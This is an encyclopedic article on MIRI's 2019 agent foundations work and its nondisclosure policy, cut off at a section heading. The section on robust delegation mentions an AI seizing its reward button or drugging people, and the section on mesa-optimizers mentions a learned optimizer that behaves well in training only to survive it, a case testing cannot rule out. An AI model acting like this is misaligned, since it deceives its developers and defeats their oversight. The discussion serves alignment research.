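# MIRI and agent foundations research in 2019

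## Agent foundations and "Embedded Agency"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2019 it worked on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was still a senior researcher there in 2019. Nate Soares was executive director, and Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer. MIRI divided its research that year between a mostly private, software-heavy programme and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what counts as good reasoning and decision-making for an agent in the real world.

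Soares and Benya Fallenstein listed the problems of agent foundations in a 2014 technical agenda. In October 2018, two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, regrouped them around a single puzzle in *Embedded Agency*, first released as a series of posts (Demski and Garrabrant 2018). A paper version followed in February 2019 (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), and the two enlarged every version in August 2020. The 2014 agenda named things worth understanding for the sake of alignment, whereas Demski and Garrabrant start from a mystery about how agency works at all and expect the practical use to come later. Their approach fits what MIRI calls deconfusion, research meant to make it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

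### An agent inside its world

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, as well as every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not part of the game.

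The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, a model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment and gives each program of ℓ bits that generates one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. No computer can run AIXI, and it has to be larger and more powerful than any environment it considers.

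Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. Four complications follow:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. Her decision is one more event in the world.
- She is smaller than the world, so no exact model of it fits in her head.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and may spoil her goals in doing so.
- She consists of the same stuff as everything else, in parts that can work against one another.

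Demski and Garrabrant derive four subproblems from these: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warn that the four overlap. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it harder to separate her choice from its effects.

### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

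Alexei has a function from his actions to rewards, so he can choose by searching for the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function, because only one of her actions will ever happen. To compare her options, she needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if she took each action, including the ones she will not take.

The five-and-ten problem shows how self-knowledge can interfere with an agent's decisions. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take some action A. P(A) is then zero, so the ordinary formula for the probability of an outcome B given A, P(B and A) / P(A), becomes 0/0. The agent cannot use it to predict what would happen if it took A.

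An agent that reasons by logical proof does worse. Suppose A() is the agent's choice and U() is the money it ends up with, so U() is 5 if A() is 5, and 10 if A() is 10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Since the real payoffs are 5 and 10, one would expect it to find no such proof.

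Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, upsets this expectation. If a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
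2. Then A() = 5 and U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() = 10 is false. In classical logic an if-then sentence with a false first part is true whatever comes after, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The agent's formal system can follow these steps, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though nothing in it is false. The sentence "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10. The mistake is using that sentence to choose an action. Searching longer for proofs does not help, since it makes the agent more likely to find this one.

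The example is slightly contrived, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. An agent that instead acts on the shortest proof it finds about both payoffs will take the $10 here. But if the universe is harder to predict and its payoffs stay the same, the shortest proof is again spurious.

Uncertainty alone does not make an agent's counterfactuals sensible, so another common reply, that a real agent is never certain what it will do, does not solve the problem. Suppose a robot nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would fare badly, so the robot concludes that turning right is bad and keeps turning left. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, and to learn from the results often works, but it can teach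 the wrong lesson when others are predicting the agent. For example, someone who wants to be a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who could detect a settled disposition to steal would not hire them.

An agent's best choice can depend on situations it knows are not real. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's games, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents every time. Updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looked best before any observation, gives the better result here, but it assumes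 that the earlier self could foresee every situation.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful AI systems while relying on concepts of agency that fail on a choice between two banknotes. They do not predict that AI systems will forgo money for lack of a theory of counterfactuals.

### World-models and logical uncertainty

A small agent cannot foresee every situation. Bayesian learning starts from a set of hypotheses and shifts weight towards those that predict well, and most of its guarantees assume that the set contains the true world. Emmy's set cannot contain the true world. If she gives a hypothesis the starting weight *w*, her predictions are still guaranteed never to do worse than that hypothesis by more than log(1/*w*) in total. But her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and her estimate of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad.

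An embedded agent's model of the world is also part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build something different, so no definite map can be right. Earlier MIRI work had produced a solution, the reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers at random wherever a definite answer would make itself false. However, agents that use it need unlimited computing power.

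Even with a correct model, Emmy would face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what she already knows but that she has not had time to work out. She might know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still not know what will happen tomorrow. Standard probability theory does not allow for this because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An ideal Bayesian who knows the rules of chess, for example, already knows whether White can force a win.

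Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and updating on each new proof doesn't solve the problem. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. Every hypothesis the agent can compute is therefore wrong somewhere, and the agent's beliefs oscillate as proofs come in. The usual Bayesian test of sound belief also fails here. It requires that nobody be able to make a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose the agent money, but anyone who has worked out more consequences than Emmy can make one against her.

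In 2016, Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor weakened the test until a computer program could pass it. Their method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60 percent. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run efficiently. The prices pass the test if no such trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm achieves this by simulating more and more traders, capping what each can lose, and setting each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain essentially nothing.

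The prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient method can detect, because otherwise some trader would get rich by exploiting it. For example, if no efficient method can predict a digit far out in the expansion of π better than guessing, the price of each of the ten possible values settles near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digit. However, these guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

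### Robust delegation

An agent faces the problem of robust delegation when it hands its goals to something more capable than itself, either by building a helper or by continuing to learn. A person building an AI system faces this problem, and so does an AI system that rewrites itself, because an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment.

The first agent would hardly need a successor if it could check the successor's every move, so it has to trust the successor without predicting what it will do, much as a driver plans a route through a new city and leaves the details to a later self. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here as well. If the agent trusts a successor that reasons in the same formal system, it accepts "if my successor proves P, then P" for every P. By the theorem, it can then prove every P, true or false. An agent that trusts its later self without grounds can stay consistent,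 but it may put a task off forever because it is always confident that it will do the work later.

The successor also needs the right goal. Demski and Garrabrant see the main danger in Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what one wants once somebody optimizes for it. They distinguish four mechanisms. The regressional one arises because a measure is a noisy guide to the goal, so basketball players picked by height alone will be less good than the general trend suggested. The extremal one arises when strong optimization pushes a measure into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. The causal one arises when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. The adversarial one arises when an intelligent agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

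"Embedded Agency" considers quantilizers, an idea of Taylor's, as a defense against extremal Goodhart. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a trusted range of actions. If the measure is wrong by *c* on average over that range, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*, so picking from the top 1 percent multiplies the error by at most a hundred. Nobody has shown how to obtain the trusted range, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it rewrites itself.

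Learning the goal from feedback creates its own problems. If people reward the system by pressing a button, it can get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing them. A system that judges each plan by its current estimate of what people value has no such incentive, because seizing the button scores poorly by that estimate. But it might still find it convenient to give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

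### Subsystem alignment and mesa-optimizers

Parts of a single agent can also have conflicting goals. A house-building agent might hand the staircase to a subprocess that optimizes only the stairs, and end up with a bad house. Careful design may prevent this when someone designs the subprocess, but the problem is harder when the subprocess is found by search. Machine learning searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for good outcomes by a different standard.

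Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named such a program a mesa-optimizer and the training process that finds it the base optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimizer's goal match the one it was selected for. The standard illustration is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things. The paper came out on 11 June 2019 and was developed alongside "Embedded Agency". Garrabrant is one of its five authors, and Demski and Garrabrant had cited a draft as "The Inner Alignment Problem". They had used the term "optimization daemons" and switched to "mesa-optimizers" in 2020, according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020).

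A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might score well in training only to survive it. In a passage added in 2020, Demski and Garrabrant explain why testing cannot rule this out in general. Their example is a program of length *L* that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. To be sure the program is safe, an observer who cannot read the code must wait for the longest time that any program of that length can run before printing its first 0. As a function of *L*, this time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.

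### Reception and later work

Users of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, voted on the best posts of 2018. "Embedded Agents", the opening instalment, ranked first of 75, according to the *2018 Review*. Only 59 of 430 eligible users voted, though the organisers thought higher turnout would very probably not have changed the top places much. The vote reflects opinion on a forum where MIRI's own researchers write, and a post by Yudkowsky came second. Larks (2018), in *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, found MIRI's agent foundations work "rarely locally applicable, so hard to independently judge the quality".

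Better evidence comes from people who built on the text. Garriga Alonso's seminar *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduced it to Cambridge engineers in January 2019. The attendees of MIRI's summer fellows programme spent 22 August 2019 writing up their ideas. Pace (2019) collected the thirty-odd posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, and several use the text's vocabulary. One of them, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* (2019), posted under the name lemonhope, proposes a test world in which agents are short programs in a shared computer memory and can read and overwrite one another. Lemonhope wanted dilemmas such as five-and-ten to arise inside that world, and thought the most likely failure was that automated search would find winning agents nobody could understand.

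MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) listed a post by John Wentworth among its highlights. The post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (Wentworth, 2019), claimed that the four subproblems mostly reduce to the problem of how to throw away information about a system and still reliably predict some of its behaviour, as a street map does. Wentworth argued that working out which questions a small map can answer about a large territory should lead to rules for maps that contain themselves. Demski replied that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is, so a theory that left it until later could start from the wrong place. They also disagreed about whether to begin with an agent that makes a single decision or one that learns over time. Wentworth continued this work in *Abstraction 2020*, a series that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for.

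The term spread to other institutions. Russell's *Progress Report* (2020) listed a theory of embedded agency among the future plans of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *REALab*, by Uesato, Ngo and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), presented a platform for experiments on agents that can tamper with their own feedback. Standard models of reinforcement learning assume that this feedback is secure. Miles's *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (2021) extended those models to environments that can alter an agent's sensors and how it learns.

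Garrabrant next developed Cartesian frames, in 2020. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of things the agent could do, a set *E* of things the environment could do, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. The same set of worlds allows many frames, so the boundary between agent and environment is a choice of description. A frame also lets one define what the agent controls. The agent can ensure a result if some option in *A* leads to it whatever the environment does. Garrabrant then turned to finite factored sets, a related theory of time and causation, and discussed how it bears on embedded agency in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

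Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, later returned to the question of whether it fails as an embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) noted that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct repair would fail. This repair, called joint AIXI, uses a single predictor for both the agent's actions and its observations, so that the agent's own behaviour is part of the world to be explained.

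Wyeth and Hutter proved that when the reward simply equals the action, 0 or 1, some sequence of actions keeps joint AIXI from ever reliably learning this rule, which ordinary AIXI does learn. Rescaling the predictor so that its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The failure also needs an adversary to pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence itself. They view more favorably the version of AIXI that MIRI researchers had built with reflective oracles, in which the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. That version still assumes unlimited computing power, and they could not say how it would handle self-improvement.

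## The nondisclosure policy and the private research

MIRI's work on agent foundations was public, but MIRI kept most of its newer programme private. On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) outlined that programme in *2018 Update* and announced that most of MIRI's future results would stay inside the organisation. Several MIRI staff wrote the text, and Soares signed it. The text's case for both the programme and the secrecy depends on the idea of deconfusion.

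### Deconfusion and Dewey's doubt

Soares illustrates deconfusion with infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but Georg Cantor and others later worked out the concepts, so by twenty Soares could think clearly about the subject. In Cantor's theory, two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members. An infinite collection therefore keeps its size when it gains eight members, and subtracting infinity from both sides has no definite meaning. Soares did not need Cantor's talent to learn this, and he hoped that a few researchers could likewise work out concepts for AI alignment that everyone else could then learn.

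Soares thought alignment still lacked such concepts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reasons only about a Go board, and some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But he could not say precisely what "reasoning about the real world" means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits seems to be doing it, unlike a chess program.

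Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out his doubts about this kind of research in 2017. He called it "highly reliable agent design", a name from MIRI's own agenda. He gave it about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, assuming that the work matured and little other alignment research took place. After allowing for other research, he put the chance that it would be very helpful at about 10 percent. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, rank it among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

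Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, had helped anyone find or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of the papers for Open Philanthropy, which tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey recognised that experts can overlook good work, and he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But there he could rely on the judgement of a few philosophers who had studied the theory seriously, and he had no comparable support for the rest of MIRI's research.

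Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction or functional decision theory, "and they're not supposed to". Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. This answers the objection that engineers cannot use the theories, but only part of Dewey's doubt. Dewey had already treated the research as basic science, and he expected outside researchers to recognise good basic science. Soares replied, in effect, that a newly clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, and that AI has no venue for papers reporting that their authors have become less confused. Both may be true, but then outsiders have little evidence by which to judge the research. Soares conceded that the evidence of deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from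 practical demonstrations.

### What MIRI disclosed about the new programme

The new research directions grew out of ideas that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had each had, and Fallenstein had started a forerunner about three years earlier. The aim was still deconfusion, but researchers would now build software to test their intuitions. Soares gave the main themes:

- **Optimization.** MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. The alternative had to be as widely applicable, and transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as cheap.
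- **Transparent cognition.** Researchers wanted to build parts of a thinking system that people could understand as thinking, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.
- **Experiments.** They were testing some specific alignment problems that were deeper than any that people had previously put into a computational environment.

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that gives every expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and rejects programs whose types do not fit together. The researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such languages. In type theory, a type can represent a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of that statement. Soares promised recruits clear feedback from code that type-checks or a proof that goes through. One question he hoped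 the work would clarify was whether there is a loophole-free way to cap the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. Such a cap would be directly relevant to mesa-optimizers.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, explained the motive for the research in a public question-and-answer session in November 2019. Speaking for himself, he said that ordinary machine learning would produce systems that nobody could interpret, whose inner alignment nobody could fix, and whose goals might shift as they improved themselves. He saw no hope of aligning very powerful systems without understanding much more clearly what one was building. He spent about half his time on technical work, most of it private, and would say only that it involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs.

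MIRI never described the optimization methods it was studying, the alignment problems it had turned into experiments, or what those experiments found, so readers had to guess. In the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, which shared the announcement on LessWrong, Charlie Steiner doubted that any replacement for neural networks could recognise cats without being very complicated. Steiner suggested instead breaking the complexity into reusable pieces, each small enough for a person to understand. Outsiders could not tell whether this resembled MIRI's work. Soares did say that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and that most outsiders would probably find the work only academically interesting.

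He also reported that, while working on the new directions, he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In December 2019 Ben Pace, who had collected the summer fellows' posts that August, was still hoping MIRI would write up the result.

### How the policy worked

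Under the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares did not name a person or committee with the power to decide. MIRI could also release a finding without publishing it, by sharing it only with other closed safety groups or with groups that took security seriously. Soares expected some delays to be very long, because it can take years to see where an idea leads.

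MIRI kept some research private before it announced the policy. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said that work on some exploratory directions would stay private until at least late that year, and gave two of the same reasons: the risk of speeding up AI and the attention that researchers would otherwise spend weighing the safety of each result. By the time of its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI was withholding many of its results, though it still published some work, including posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

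Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already stated in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

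### The reasons for secrecy

Soares's first reason for the policy was that MIRI was in a hurry. It thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the broad abilities of a person, was a likely cause of catastrophe, and it did not know how much time was left. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that others would gain much from them. He compared MIRI's current output to the laboratory notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore while they waited for James Clerk Maxwell to turn Faraday's discoveries into a few equations. Soares added, as a minor consideration, that privacy would help researchers concentrate because they would not have to imagine how their work looked to outsiders.

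He was more concerned that ideas about alignment might help people build more capable AI, and he used two comparisons to show why this is hard to foresee. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. The method tracks possible error but does not make calculations faster, so its inventor can publish it without fear of speeding anything up. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot classify a photograph by itself and one can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing it might do harm if it turned out like probability theory.

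The case for hurrying somewhat conflicts with the case for caution about publishing. If AGI is close and will come from deep learning, MIRI's ideas have little time to influence how people build it, so publishing them is less dangerous. Publishing is most dangerous if AGI is far off, but then there is less need to hurry. Soares acknowledged that short timelines weakened the case for caution. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

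Soares said that the worry about capabilities also made him and others flinch away from ideas whose possible uses they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long process. The policy let them have an idea first and then judge whether it was safe to release. David Manheim, co-author of the 2022 paper with Rice, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give someone ideas for an attack. The evidence for the benefit at MIRI comes from the researchers' own accounts, and Soares offered no measure of whether the closed sessions produced better ideas.

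### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs of the policy:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism and fewer ideas from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
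- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and strain relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to make up for the loss in recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere. MIRI would probably accept the other drawbacks in full. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's work significantly on balance, and he thought it was now workable because money was less of a constraint and outreach was no longer what MIRI did best.

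Some of the people the policy would hinder replied under Bensinger's post. The user TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, understood the reasons for the policy but did not want to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson thought that Soares had overlooked future researchers, who learn a field by reading what is available and may join MIRI years later. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. This would have saved most of the writing time that Soares wanted to avoid, but it would not have helped with results whose safety was in doubt.

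### Exceptions in 2019

The policy allowed some public work. When Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, announced in 2019 that he was joining MIRI, he said his own research would remain public by default. MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. He intended to keep working with researchers at other institutions and to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk.

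Soares said that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. He did not say what happened when they disagreed. The policy, he said, was for researchers who felt uneasy about publishing. He added that machine learning rewards publication so strongly that people often decide too quickly that a result is safe to publish, and he wanted people at MIRI to feel comfortable deciding against it.

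Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, said that the policy had no direct effect on her. She used her own judgement before and after it came in, and made the vast majority of her work public. She held back mostly early, undeveloped ideas. If she thought that a line of research would increase risk, she did not pursue it. This approach avoids secrecy, but it gives up the kind of research that Soares wanted his colleagues to feel free to explore.

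Shlegeris was concerned that the research would suffer because very engaged outsiders could no longer contribute. He was not very worried about losing criticism from people who would not have engaged deeply with MIRI's work anyway. He also described a conversation with a safety researcher from another organisation in which each knew things from work that they could not tell the other. He said that several groups held beliefs about alignment that rested on arguments they were reluctant to share with one another.

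### Larks and the commenters

In December 2019, the pseudonymous analyst Larks published another annual review of AI safety charities, comparing what each had produced with what it spent. Larks objected to MIRI's nondisclosure policy on the grounds that donors cannot give money to people just because they say they are doing good. An organisation that publishes nothing may have important secrets, but it may also have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing that its secrets are exciting, or have something to hide. Larks thought MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, but took this to show only that they believed in their work, since talented teams have spent years in isolation on pointless projects. Larks also argued that hiding the best work weakens the field and makes it look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it.

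Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research, then complained that it was hiding its best work. Pace, who had mixed feelings about the secrecy, found this funny, but the two complaints are compatible. A donor who cannot see the research does not know whether the money was wasted on bad work or paid for good work that other researchers cannot build on.

Pace was not worried about abuse and thought MIRI was working much as before, with more direction. His better argument was that openness had not achieved much. He had tried for years to follow the research of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others, but did not understand it until Garrabrant and Demski explained it well. MIRI had also written many formal papers for a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and by his account hardly anyone read or built on them. A few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, engaged with the work, but mostly to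 say they did not see why it would succeed.

Another commenter cited an exception, saying that Open Philanthropy had asked people to evaluate MIRI's work and then made a substantial donation because it liked the paper on logical induction. Pace agreed, and recalled that the funder had thought poorly of the earlier work. If they remembered correctly, a single published result had changed a sceptical funder's mind, which is the kind of check Larks wanted. Pace said this was one reason he wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years.

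Larks and Pace also disagreed about how far to trust MIRI's reports on itself. MIRI had said that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, on the grounds that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation is or how keen it is to sell itself. Pace replied that a disappointing report is less likely to be salesmanship than a glowing one. That is a reason to believe MIRI was being candid, but even a candid report is weak evidence about the quality of the private research.

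Kosoy accepted that donors may judge an organisation only by what it publishes, but denied that secrecy should rule an organisation out. She compared private research to management overhead, which also uses up money without producing anything a donor can see. This is the most workable answer for a donor, who can support MIRI if its public work alone justifies the cost and treat anything else as a bonus. But it does not help someone decide whether the private programme itself deserves money. Larks was right on that question, because MIRI had published almost nothing by which to judge the programme.

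The objection that secrecy hurt the field also holds, though it is hard to say how much the field lost. Pace himself thought the secrecy "pretty bad" for public discussion of existential risk. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, called MIRI's secrecy understandable but complained that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or what had worked or failed. Knowing about failed attempts would have helped researchers such as TurnTrout avoid repeating them.

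### Accounts by former researchers

Two former researchers have described the secrecy from the inside, one before the 2018 announcement and the other several years after it. Jessica Taylor, a co-inventor of logical induction, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled that secrecy increased sharply when MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. Researchers weren't even supposed to ask, in case someone had to reveal that they were working on a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalled pressure not to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the subject might make AGI arrive sooner.

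Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but had misconstrued some of their conversations. His examples did not concern the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Another commenter said such rules are normal in classified government work, but admitted not knowing how MIRI applied them. Soares wanted secrecy towards the outside world so that MIRI's researchers could think freely together, but a ban on asking about one another's work prevents some of that.

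Thomas Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023 on a later MIRI project, in a small team that Soares loosely mentored. He said in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) that the team could share its own ideas but needed approval to share Soares's. The two were hard to separate because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Sharing anything required a long conversation about which ideas it had come from, which discouraged the team from sharing at all. Kwa thought they had been too cautious. When they eventually talked to Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares replied that under the agreement the team owed its confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, one of its members, and to Hebbar's judgement, and that he had perhaps failed to make this clear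 to the others.

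## Public work on decision theory and logical uncertainty

The mathematical work that MIRI kept public in 2019 was largely about how an agent should choose when others can predict it. Much of it appeared as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where critics replied in the comments. This work started from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, in which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that neither of the two standard theories of rational choice describes an ideal that an AI system could usefully approximate. They pointed to the newer ideas of choosing whole policies instead of single acts and of using logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of the agent's own program, were different.

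### Newcomb's problem and four theories

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a 2021 AXRP interview that such a predictor is possible in principle, since brains obey the laws of physics and a big enough computer could simulate them.

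Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the player's choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential player takes one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a choice is judged only by what it causes, and the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability *q*, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both adds $1,000, whatever *q* is. A player who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000.

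EDT also has a problem case, called the smoking lesion. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to prevent cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares intended functional decision theory (FDT) to get both cases right. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the procedure, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on any prediction of the procedure.

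Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai originated, has the agent follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. UDT and EDT recommend different choices when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, whereas a UDT agent takes only the box with the million, because having that policy gets the box filled. FDT agrees with UDT here, and Demski regarded FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this kind.

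MIRI's main success with academic philosophers that year was *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on FDT by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. They had presented it at a workshop in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a lightly edited version in 2019. The paper offers new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT and argues that FDT handles them all (Levinstein and Soares 2020). In one, the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action would do better whatever the state of the world. The title refers to an old puzzle in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As soon as a causal agent decides to flee to Aleppo, it has reason to think Death is there and that it should stay in Damascus, but deciding to stay gives it the same reason to flee.

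The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed an earlier FDT paper, by Yudkowsky and Soares, for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after a previous round of review. Schwarz published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to explain why the theory had trouble gaining a hearing in philosophy and why he thought it was wrong.

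### MacAskill's bomb

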